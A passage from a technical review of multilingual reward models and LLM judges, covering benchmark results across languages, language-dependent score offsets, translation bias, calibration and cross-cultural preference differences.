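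English scores predicted the order of the models well, with a correlation of 0.92 between English and multilingual accuracy. Multilingual averages ranged from 53 to 84 percent, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation is less useful for choosing between two models with similar English scores, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops from English to other languages.

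Translation quality accounts for some of that drop. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower when the team replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model. Google's translations also contain errors, so better ones might have narrowed the gap further.

Average accuracy across all the models was highest in Portuguese (68.7 percent) and lowest in Arabic (62.8 percent). Models generally did better in languages with more data, but the size of this effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 81.9 percent in Persian to 85.2 percent in French. Tülu 2.5, a classifier with 13 billion parameters, scored 75.2 percent in Portuguese and 56.3 percent in Hindi, not far above guessing. Almost all the languages are in the top three of six classes in a standard ranking by available data, so these results provide little evidence about languages with scarce data.

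### Pairs made for each language

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argued against translating a whole English benchmark, because translation can introduce errors that invalidate the labels and leaves out problems specific to multilingual use. Their benchmark, *MM-EVAL*, covers 18 languages in five main parts, each built differently.

| Part | How the team made the pairs | Pairs | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
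| Reasoning | AI-written solutions to translated maths problems, one right and one wrong | 1,970 | 11 |
| Language mixing | Answers by GPT-4o that the team revised, against copies with foreign words inserted | 1,203 | 7 |
| Safety | New refusals, against machine-translated harmful answers | 914 | 10 |
| Linguistics | Questions on rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, from word lists in each language | 450 | 6 |
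| Chat | Conversations that people wrote and ranked | 444 | 7 |

A sixth part compares scores for the same content in 122 languages, and so concerns language offsets more than rankings.

The best of the twelve evaluators was a classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 76.2 percent, followed by GPT-4 with 74.6 percent. Classifiers can therefore do better than generative judges outside English, although Skywork's lead came largely from the safety part, where it scored 81.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 42.6 percent.

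Son and colleagues count a language as low-resource if it makes up at most 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. In these languages, average accuracy was 12.8 percent lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4 percent lower on safety. Accuracy on reasoning was higher, probably because the model that wrote the solutions makes more obvious mistakes in languages it handles poorly, so the wrong solution is easier to spot. A judge could therefore score higher in Swahili than in English even if it handles Swahili less well.

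Son and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict practical usefulness. Five reward models each chose the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. MM-Eval scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the results ($p = 0.027$), while scores on RewardBench and M-RewardBench were almost unrelated to them. The support for MM-Eval is weaker than it looks because the test included only five models, 40 percent of MM-Eval consists of mathematics, and models from the same Qwen2.5 family wrote the solutions in both the benchmark and the test. But like the results of Pombal and colleagues, the test suggests that accuracy on a translated benchmark can be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

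### Language, translation and difficulty

M-RewardBench uses the same content in every language, so if a model scores lower in Korean than in English, the reason is not simply that the Korean questions cover harder subjects. The model may understand Korean less well, the translation may have distorted the pair of answers, or Korean readers may prefer the other answer. Trying a second translator helps estimate the effect of translation errors, and asking native speakers helps estimate how often the labels are wrong. Neither check measures how well the model would do on prompts that Korean users write themselves.

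MM-Eval's chat part comes closer to that use. People wrote the conversations in each language and ranked the answers, so translation errors and borrowed labels aren't a concern. However, the German and Spanish conversations differ, and one set may have more answers that are close in quality, so a difference in accuracy between them can't be attributed to language. The reasoning part has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the questions match across languages and only the solutions differ.

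A benchmark could separate the effects of language and translation by translating in both directions. Suppose that translating English-written pairs into Korean lowers a model's accuracy by 6 points, and translating Korean-written pairs into English raises it by 2. Let $L$ be the accuracy lost because the text is Korean and $T$ the accuracy lost because it is a translation. Then $L + T = 6$ and $L - T = 2$, so $L$ is 4 and $T$ is 2. This calculation assumes that the two losses add and that translation lowers accuracy equally in both directions. The benchmark would also need labels from speakers of each language.

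### Scores in 2026

The best recent data on the accuracy gap between English and other languages come from *mR3*, which reports English and multilingual results for over 20 judges under the same set-up. Among the 15 that scored above 85 percent on M-RewardBench, English accuracy was 0.5 to 3.0 points higher than the average for the other languages.

The mR3 judges read a task, a scoring guide and one or more answers, then write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The team built the training data by having a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge examples under three combinations of English and the example's own language. They kept the examples it judged correctly under all three, dropped any that a smaller model always got right, and trained on 100,000 of the rest, in 72 languages. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter mR3 judge with the Qwen3 model it started from, R3 (an earlier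 judge built on the same model with only English data) and NVIDIA's multilingual judge. Scores are in percent, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Judge | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | Gap | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 84.3 |
| R3-14B, English data | 91.0 | 88.1 | 2.9 | 84.0 |
| mR3-14B, 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 | 86.1 |
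| NVIDIA 49B, 13 languages | 89.6 | 89.0 | 0.6 | 76.3 |

Training judges on English data widened the accuracy gap between English and the other languages, mostly because English accuracy rose while accuracy in the other languages fell slightly. Multilingual training improved accuracy in English and in the other languages. The comparison is imperfect because this R3 version trained on only about 4,000 examples. NVIDIA's judge has the smallest gap of the four, partly because its English score is the lowest.

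The NVIDIA and mR3 judges are nearly tied on M-RewardBench but almost 10 points apart on MM-Eval. Neither benchmark fully predicts how useful the judges are for training. The mR3 team used each judge to label preference pairs, then trained the same language model on them with DPO. On instructions in 23 languages, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1 percent to 47.0 percent with NVIDIA's judge and 45.2 percent with mR3. But the model trained with mR3 did better on tests of regional knowledge and multilingual mathematics.

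DIBJudge has the highest M-RewardBench score in these studies, 91.4 percent (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*). It has eight billion parameters and was trained on the same examples as mR3. It scored 91.0 percent in English, so on this benchmark it performs no worse on average in other languages than in English.

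Score gaps are more reliable when one team measured both scores in the same way than when the scores come from different papers. GPT-4o scored 81.1 percent on M-RewardBench in the 2024 study and 85.8 percent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. That difference is larger than the language gap of any strong judge, and it presumably comes from the prompts and other details of the setup.

Those figures are all for generative judges. For classifiers, *CroCo* reports scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on English preferences but started from a multilingual model. It averaged 88.2 percent over the 23 languages, while the best classifier in the 2024 study, also with eight billion parameters, averaged 76.2 percent. Even allowing for differences in set-up, English-trained classifiers have clearly improved in other languages.

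*CroCo* gives no English score for this classifier, so its gap from English is unknown, but its accuracy varies by language. It averaged 90.7 percent in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies about 87.3 percent in the remaining languages, or about 3 points lower. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger generative judge, are 91.3 and 90.6 percent, a difference of less than 1 point.

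### A preference for translated text

A translated benchmark can miss an error that matters in practice, a preference for machine-translated text over human-written text. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of texts, one written by a human and the other a copy machine-translated into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders, kept the cases where GPT-4o chose the same text twice, and calculated how often it preferred the machine version. It rarely did in languages with a lot of data, but did much more often in languages with little. The human texts were themselves translations, from a dataset available in 122 languages, so the test mostly compares machine translation with careful translation rather than with original writing.

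The judge was more likely to prefer the machine version when that version's internal representation was closer to the average English one, or when its text was easier to predict from its English translation. These are only correlations, but they suggest another reason to be wary of training for similarity between languages, because awkward, translated phrasing may be part of what makes a text's representation resemble English.

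M-RewardBench can't reliably detect a judge's preference for machine-translated text. Both answers in each pair went through Google Translate, so the effect on their scores should mostly cancel. The preference would matter when one answer is fluent and the other reads like a translation, as can happen when a reward model ranks a language model's answers. It may also have lowered scores on MM-Eval's safety part, where only the harmful answer is machine-translated, although Son and colleagues attribute the low scores to the deliberately deceptive prompts.

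DIBJudge is designed to remove the preference by splitting its representation in two. One part learns to predict the two measurements. The judge produces its verdict from the other part, which keeps as little information as it needs. A penalty discourages the two parts from varying together. In one test, the machine version won 8 percent of the consistent judgments, compared with 25 percent after ordinary training on the same data.

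### Languages with less data

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare pairs of answers to questions about images. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an English benchmark into 24 other languages, the usual ones plus Bengali and Kazakh. They gave each judge every pair in both orders.

| Judge | English | Average of 25 languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
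| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6% | 68.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9% | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0% | 58.8% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 scored about 1 point lower in Kazakh than in English, while the best open judge scored almost 8 points lower. Yet the open judge's average over all languages was less than 1 point below its English score. An average gap near zero can therefore hide a serious loss in one language, especially when most of the others are European.

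Kazakh was also the lowest-scoring language for 10 of 15 open judges on a second set of questions, about charts. GPT-5 produced the labels for this set, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-5. In a sample of 300 pairs, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5's choice 93.5 percent of the time.

Translation quality had a much larger effect here than in the 2024 study. The average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8 percent to 64.4 percent with one weaker Gemini translator and to 58.1 percent with another. The four or five Qwen models tested still ranked in the same order, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages reflect the judges' behaviour. The stable ranking supports the comparison between judges, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss in Kazakh comes from translation. If Gemini 3 Pro translates worse into Kazakh than into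 French, some of that loss comes from poorer translation.

African languages are missing from both this benchmark and M-RewardBench. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested generative judges on pairs of answers in the same language. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian languages such as Chinese and Indonesian, and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. The paper suggests that closeness to English may matter in addition to the amount of training data. These two effects are hard to separate because many of the languages closest to English also have the most text.

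## Can rankings be right while scores differ between languages?

A reward model can rank answers correctly in two languages and still give the same content much higher scores in one of them. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect this gap, because each comparison depends only on the order of two scores in the same language. The gap matters when a developer compares scores across languages or applies one cut-off to every language.

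### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, from a University of Cambridge team, tested four generative judges and four reward models on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, taken from RewardBench and its translations in M-RewardBench. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models' average standardized scores ranged from −0.54 in English to 0.54 in Greek.

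Reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. Most evaluators agreed on which languages were near the top and bottom, but not on the size of the differences. The language averages of two reward models built on Llama had a correlation of 0.59, while the correlation for some other pairs was close to zero. Developers therefore have to measure the score differences between languages separately for each model.

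The team then set a cut-off at the median score for each model and category, and counted how many answers exceeded it in each language. For the reward models, the share of answers above the cut-off differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. This figure appears to be an average over the four models, because one of them had a larger gap on safety prompts.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 93 percent of English safety pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian ones correctly, but 23 percent of the English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both languages, the model correctly preferred an answer that challenged the premise to one that accepted it. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cut-off only in Ukrainian. If scores in both languages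 follow bell curves of equal width, these acceptance rates imply that Ukrainian scores are higher by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

Only one of the eight evaluators averaged more than 90 percent pairwise accuracy on chat and safety, so the paper is too generous in describing accuracy as above 90 percent. One reward model ranked only 56 percent of Hebrew chat pairs correctly. But even where accuracy was above 95 percent, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points between languages.

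The team repeated the test with two newer judges.

| Judge | Category | Range of average scores (1–5 scale) | Correlation with resources | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Difficult chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Difficult chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

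Both judges date from 2025, so it is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same problem.

### An offset or a smaller margin?

These scores are all for rejected answers, so they don't show whether good answers also score higher in lower-resource languages. Son and colleagues tested both kinds in 122 languages. Their good answers were human-translated reading-comprehension tests, and their bad ones were incoherent tests made by shuffling passages and questions. In languages with less web text, bad answers scored higher and good answers scored lower. They showed this pattern for three evaluators, including the Skywork model from the Ukrainian example.

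Suppose a good answer scores 2 and a bad one −2 in English, while their translations score 1 and −1. Measuring only the bad answer suggests an offset of +1, but the average of the two scores is 0 in both languages. A pure offset would leave the margin between the answers at 4, but here it has fallen to 2, which makes ranking errors more likely.

The Cambridge data probably contain both effects. After the team subtracted each language's average, the standard deviation of the reward models' scores was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian, a difference that a constant offset can't produce.

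### Could translation explain the difference?

M-RewardBench relies on machine translation, which could raise scores by obscuring the flaw that made an answer worse or by producing a style that evaluators prefer. Zhang and colleagues found such a preference in GPT-4o, mainly in languages with little data.

An equal bonus for all translated text would explain little of the difference in scores between languages. English, the only untranslated language, scored just 0.16 below Chinese and Indonesian on the standardized scale, while the translated languages differed from one another by up to 0.92. To explain these gaps, translation would have to affect scores in some languages far more than in others. This is possible, because both translation quality and the preference that Zhang and colleagues found vary. However, bad answers also scored higher in lower-resource languages in the human-translated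 texts used by Son and colleagues, so machine translation is unlikely to be the whole cause. Scoring human and machine translations of the same answers would help to separate the effect of machine translation from other causes.

### Could uncertainty explain it?

The Cambridge team suggests that evaluators are more lenient when they are less certain. To test this, they measured how improbable each answer was according to the language model that each reward model was built on. They added up the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the fragments into which the model splits text. Languages with higher totals tended to receive higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the reward models combined.

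This evidence is weaker than it looks. For one Llama-based model, the average total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the averages per token were 34.0 and 33.5. The total therefore mostly reflects how many tokens the text is split into. The team argues that dividing by the number of tokens hides real difficulty. But guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give an average of about 12, so values above 30 suggest an error in the calculation.

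The team also measured uncertainty without token probabilities, by sampling five written judgments of each answer from two generative judges and measuring how much their meanings differed. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. This supports a link between scores and uncertainty, although less training text could cause both the disagreement and the higher scores.

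Uncertainty doesn't seem to fully explain the score differences between languages. Adding language to a regression that already included the token-based measure improved its predictions in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category. Within a single language, less probable answers often scored lower in the chat categories, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Those comparisons may also reflect answer length, because longer answers have higher totals.

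### When does an offset change a decision?

The score of an answer in language $L$ can be written as $q + b_L$, where $q$ is the score its content would receive without any language effect and $b_L$ is the language offset. If two answers are in the same language, $b_L$ cancels when their scores are compared, so the ranking is unaffected.

If answer A is in English and answer B is in Korean, the reward model prefers A only when

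$$q_A - q_B > b_{\text{Korean}} - b_{\text{English}}.$$

An offset can therefore reverse a comparison when it favours the worse answer by more than the margin. The two messages to the professor scored 2.0 and 0.5 in English, a margin of 1.5. With a Korean offset of −2.5, the Korean version of the better message scores −0.5, which is lower than the 0.5 for the English version of the worse one.

Comparisons between languages sometimes favour the higher-resource language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, seven judges chose between an English answer and one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. Most preferred English answers, especially when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some judges still preferred English while others preferred the language of the question. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*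 (2025) kept each prompt in its original language and translated only the answers. Two reward models tended to favour English, while another was fairly consistent when the prompts were in Chinese.

The Cambridge team changed the language of the prompt and answer together, which may explain the different direction. A mismatch between the prompt's language and the answer's could lower the score by itself, so offsets measured with matching languages may be wrong for comparisons where only the answer's language changes.

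Applying a fixed cut-off $t$ to $q + b_L$ is the same as applying a cut-off of $t - b_L$ to $q$. So any offset changes the standard that answers have to meet, even when every ranking is correct. If scores follow a bell curve and 50 percent of English answers pass, 84 percent of the same answers would pass in a language whose scores are one standard deviation higher.

### Do judges give the same verdict in every language?

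A judge deciding whether an answer is correct also applies a kind of cut-off. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on parallel data for five tasks covering 25 languages. Every answer was a reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". They measured consistency with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 if a judge gives the same verdict in every language and 0 if its verdicts agree no more often than chance.

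They report an average κ of about 0.3, but the values in their main results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. The highest κ was 0.54, for GPT-4o on summaries. Agreement with English was often lowest in languages with little data. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised κ from 0.25 to 0.32 on one question-answering task.

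A low κ doesn't always mean frequent disagreement. GPT-3.5 had a κ of 0.14 on that question-answering task, where it called 97.7 percent of the answers correct. Verdicts that one-sided would match 95.4 percent of the time by chance, and GPT-3.5's matched in about 96 percent of comparisons between two languages. Llama 3.3 had nearly the same κ, 0.15, on translations, but it called only 53.6 percent of them correct, and its verdicts matched in about 58 percent of comparisons.

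These inconsistencies can't all come from offsets. An offset makes a judge more lenient in one language across all answers, while some disagreements may concern particular answers. Fu and Liu didn't separate these two causes or test judges on pairs of answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites results in which judges agreed with people less when scoring one answer directly (average κ of 0.31) than when choosing between two answers (0.49).

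### Offsets in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In *LANG* (2026), an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If every answer in the group is in the same language, a constant offset in that language's scores shifts each reward and the group average equally, so it cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of halving all the differences between scores.

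Neither correction works properly if the group mixes languages. Suppose it contains both messages to the professor, each in English and Korean. The English versions score 2.0 and 0.5, and the Korean versions score −0.5 and −2.0. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.46, so the advantages are 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Training then encourages the worse English message and discourages the better Korean one.

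Groups can become mixed in language without the developer intending it. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a model trained with GRPO was rewarded only for correct answers, and its reasoning on Ukrainian prompts switched almost entirely to English as accuracy rose. The model switched because it performed better in English, but a reward model's offset between languages could create a similar incentive. *LANG* avoids this by giving zero reward to any output whose reasoning or answer isn't in the language of the question.

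Other developers mix languages deliberately. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, sampled answers in several languages because some contain knowledge that others lack. Their reward was an answer's similarity $s$ to a reference answer. Since translations with the same meaning had different similarities depending on the language pair, they adjusted the reward to

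$$s - \lambda(\mu_{ij} - \mu_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the average similarity of equivalent texts in languages $i$ and $j$, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The full method beat GRPO by 1.7 points on average across five benchmarks with a small Qwen model, but by only 0.1 with a small Llama model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction.

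Errors that affect only some answers don't cancel, even in a single-language group. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) checked mathematics answers by exact text matching. For Qwen3-8B, the check rejected 64 percent of correct Japanese answers and 12 percent of correct English ones. Almost all the Japanese rejections happened because the model had put the number in angle brackets. Within a group, training would favour correct answers without brackets over equally correct answers with them.

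### Calibrating scores by language

The simplest correction is to estimate each language's offset from parallel text and subtract it from the scores. The Cambridge team calculated this offset as the difference between a language's average score and the overall average. The table shows the acceptance gap between languages for the reward models, in percentage points.

| Category | Before correction | After correction |
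|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Difficult chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The paper also reports that the correction removed all the variation in average scores between languages, but subtracting the averages guarantees that. The reduction in the acceptance gap is more informative, although the team seems to have estimated and tested the offsets on the same answers. With 100 answers per language in each category, some of the remaining gap could be due to chance. The rest reflects differences in the spread of scores and in how particular answers score in particular languages. These answer-specific differences accounted for 18.8 percent of the variation left after the correction, and a single offset per language cannot remove them.

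Calibration data should include both good and bad answers. If good answers score lower and bad ones higher in one language than in others, an offset estimated only from bad answers will push that language's good answers down even further. The data should also have the same content in every language, because the quality of ordinary traffic may differ between languages. If the share of good answers differs, cut-offs that accept the same share of answers in every language make errors unavoidable, as invariant representations do. Calibration by language also depends on identifying the language correctly.

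## What if speakers of different languages prefer different answers?

If English and Korean readers prefer different answers, a reward model that ranks the two answers the same way in both languages must be wrong in one of them. This is conditional shift, and aligning representations cannot remove it because it comes from the readers. The resulting error depends on how often preferences differ. For everyday requests, the largest survey so far found wide disagreement within countries and little systematic difference between them. Countries may differ more on questions about customs and values, but few datasets measure this directly.

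### The cost of a single ranking

Take a set of parallel pairs, with the same prompts and answers in both languages, and let $p$ be the share in which the preferred answer differs. Let $e$ be the reward model's English error, and $o$ the share of pairs that it misranks in English and in which the preference also changes. If the model ranks every pair the same way in both languages, it is wrong in Korean in two cases. Either it was wrong in English and the preference stays the same, or it was right in English and the preference changes. So

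$$\varepsilon_{\text{Korean}} = (e - o) + (p - o), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{English}} + \varepsilon_{\text{Korean}} = p + 2(e - o) \ge p,$$

because $o$ can't exceed $e$. With $p = 0.1$, the two error rates add up to at least 10 percent, so their average is at least 5 percent. If every model in the class ranks pairs this way, $\lambda^*$ is at least $p$ too. The difference between labelling functions, which replaced $\lambda^*$ in the bound for invariant representations, measures the same disagreement.

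The two groups of readers may not share this error equally. A model that fits English preferences perfectly has a Korean error of 10 percent. Adding some Korean labels doesn't necessarily help. If 90 percent of the training pairs are English, a model that must use one ranking for both languages minimizes its total error by matching the English preference on every disputed pair. Its overall error is 1 percent, but its Korean error is still 10 percent.

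The analysis so far assumes that each language has one right answer per pair, but in practice readers of the same language disagree. Suppose 60 percent of English readers and 45 percent of Korean readers prefer answer A. A model that follows the majority in each language contradicts 40 percent of English readers and 45 percent of Korean readers, for a sum of 85 points. A model that picks A in both languages contradicts 40 and 55 percent, for a sum of 95. Using the same ranking for both languages adds only 10 points, and the other 85 come from disagreement within each language. Even a large $p$ can therefore add little error if the majorities are narrow.

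A reward model that takes language into account can avoid the extra error, but a linear score can do so only with a suitable representation. If the Korean vectors differ from the English ones only by a fixed displacement, the displacement cancels when two answers in the same language are compared. This cancellation makes language offsets harmless, but it also forces the score to rank answers the same way in both languages.

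A reward model can reverse a preference between languages only if its representation has an entry whose effect depends on the language. Suppose one entry measures directness and another measures politeness, but the second is nonzero only in Korean text. The direct message to the professor has the vector (1, 0) in both languages, while the polite one has (0, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Korean. With weights $(1.5, v)$, the direct message wins by 1.5 in English and by $1.5 - v$ in Korean, so the polite message wins in Korean if $v$ is above 1.5. English labels can't determine $v$, because the second entry is always 0 in English, so the developer needs Korean labels or other evidence about Korean preferences.

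### Everyday requests in five countries

Native speakers' checks of the M-RewardBench labels give only a rough estimate of $p$. Asking many people in several countries to judge the same answers would give a better one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as advice on public speaking or a headline for a travel blog. Professionals translated the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer, and the other three differed in the values they expressed.

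Most of the prompts contrasted values along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression. The team scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but many leaned clearly toward each end. The distributions were very similar across countries, and the two dimensions did not explain the differences between countries.

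Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The original survey asked about topics on which countries differ more, such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. This explanation seems right, and it is a reason not to estimate $p$ from opinion surveys alone.

However, the result doesn't prove that $p$ is small. Averaging can hide opposite preferences on individual prompts. If French readers choose the traditional answer to a question about weddings and the secular one to a question about careers, while Italian readers do the reverse, both groups average 0.5. The team also left a few prompts untranslated because they didn't transfer culturally, such as one about the SAT, an American admissions test. Preferences may differ most on prompts like these.

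In the survey, language mostly varied with country, except in India, where half the participants chose to read in Hindi and half in English. Comparing these two groups would hold the country fixed, though people who choose English probably also differ in education and region.

The measured value of $p$ also depends on which answers people get to compare. If both answers express the same values, people's choices can't reveal that their own values differ. The same team asked 21 language models to answer the prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. When one model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model to write the four answers together, and to represent diverse values, raised this to 60 percent.

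The team used the second method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap could let researchers separate majority preferences from individual disagreement, if the same prompts appear in more than one language.

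### Country, language and individual taste

Another dataset holds the language fixed while the country varies. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in English and rate the answers. They encouraged participants to raise personal values and controversial subjects, where disagreement should be largest.

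The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. But these changes are hard to interpret, because participants chose their own topics, which differed by region. Rankings based on only 100 people also varied a lot by chance. The results suggest that preferences can differ between countries even when the language is the same, but they do not provide an estimate of $p$.

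Individual differences were large here too. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model over up to three others only 45 percent of the time. People also disagreed about answers to nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" A reward model given only a user's language or country would miss much of this variation.

Some preferences seem to be widely shared. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred answers with a less human-like tone. In the PRISM data, this preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected more than 2,100 choices between story morals in 14 languages. Participants consistently preferred morals written by language models to those written by people, whether or not the moral came from their own culture, possibly because fluent, polished text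 appeals to readers everywhere. If so, English labels would help a reward model judge answers in other languages.

### Local harms

Local differences may also matter for safety. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers labelled each prompt as globally harmful or as locally harmful, meaning that recognizing the harm requires knowledge of a culture or its history. They labelled 34 percent of the prompts as local, from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino. One Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated.

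These shares are not estimates of $p$. A reader in another country might not recognize the Badjao prompt as an attack on a marginalized group, but would probably object to it once someone explained. The two readers differ in what they know, and a single ranking could be right for both. The dataset also can't be used to measure directly how preferences between answers differ, because GPT-4 produced the preference labels used for training.

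Training results fit the idea that much of the judgment is shared. The researchers trained language models with DPO on either global or local examples, mixed with general data, and measured the reduction in harmful answers.

| Safety examples used in training | Reduction in local harm | Reduction in global harm |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

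Global examples reduced local harm substantially, and local examples reduced both local and global harm the most. GPT-4 judged these answers, though, and its judgments of local harm are doubtful. In a separate check of one trained model's answers, native speakers labeled 30.5 percent harmful, while GPT-4 labeled only 14.4 percent harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between them, 79.7 percent of answers, as high, but GPT-4 labeled less than half as many answers harmful as the native speakers did. Preference labels from such a judge could make languages look more alike than labels from their speakers would.

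### CARB

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tests whether reward models recognize good answers to culturally specific questions. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai, and Vietnamese. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, including idioms. Each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

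Language models wrote the good answers using accurate reference material about the culture, and the bad ones using deliberately mismatched material. People then checked 200 sets per culture, with over 80 percent agreement. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the ten best models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Type | English | German | Korean | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of ten |
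|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 71.5 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 71.5 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 75.9 | 78.1 | 74.0 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 77.5 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

The two classifiers lead in English but trail in the other languages shown. The questions differ between cultures, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. Safety was the easiest area for the leading models, while values was the hardest and varied most between cultures.

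CARB mainly measures knowledge of different cultures. A reward model could get a perfect score on most of it by always preferring the answer that is accurate about the culture in question. The values part, which uses questions from the World Values Survey, comes closest to testing conditional shift, because people in different countries can give different majority answers to the same question.

The CARB paper also tested how changes to an answer affect its score. It took 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed the answers in four ways: altering the central cultural fact, removing explicit mentions of the culture, translating the answer and rephrasing it. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first change and little after the other three. Only one of five classifiers and two of five generative judges met this standard. The rest were more sensitive to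 the surface changes, which could misdirect the training of a language model that uses their scores.

This test may be too harsh on classifiers, because it measures changes in the score of a single answer, which include language offsets that don't affect rankings within a language. The same problem affects the CARB team's test of scoring consistency, in which they translated only the answers and calculated

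$$\text{consistency} = e^{-k|\Delta|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in score and $k$ sets how quickly consistency falls. With $k = 1$, an offset of 2.5 gives a consistency of 0.08. More accurate reward models were generally more consistent, but none was free of language bias.

Reward models can learn much of what CARB tests. The team trained generative judges to write criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict. Training rewarded both correct verdicts and criteria that made the correct verdict more likely. The data included NVIDIA's preference pairs, examples the team had prepared, and CARE, which contains native speakers' judgments of answers to culturally specific questions.

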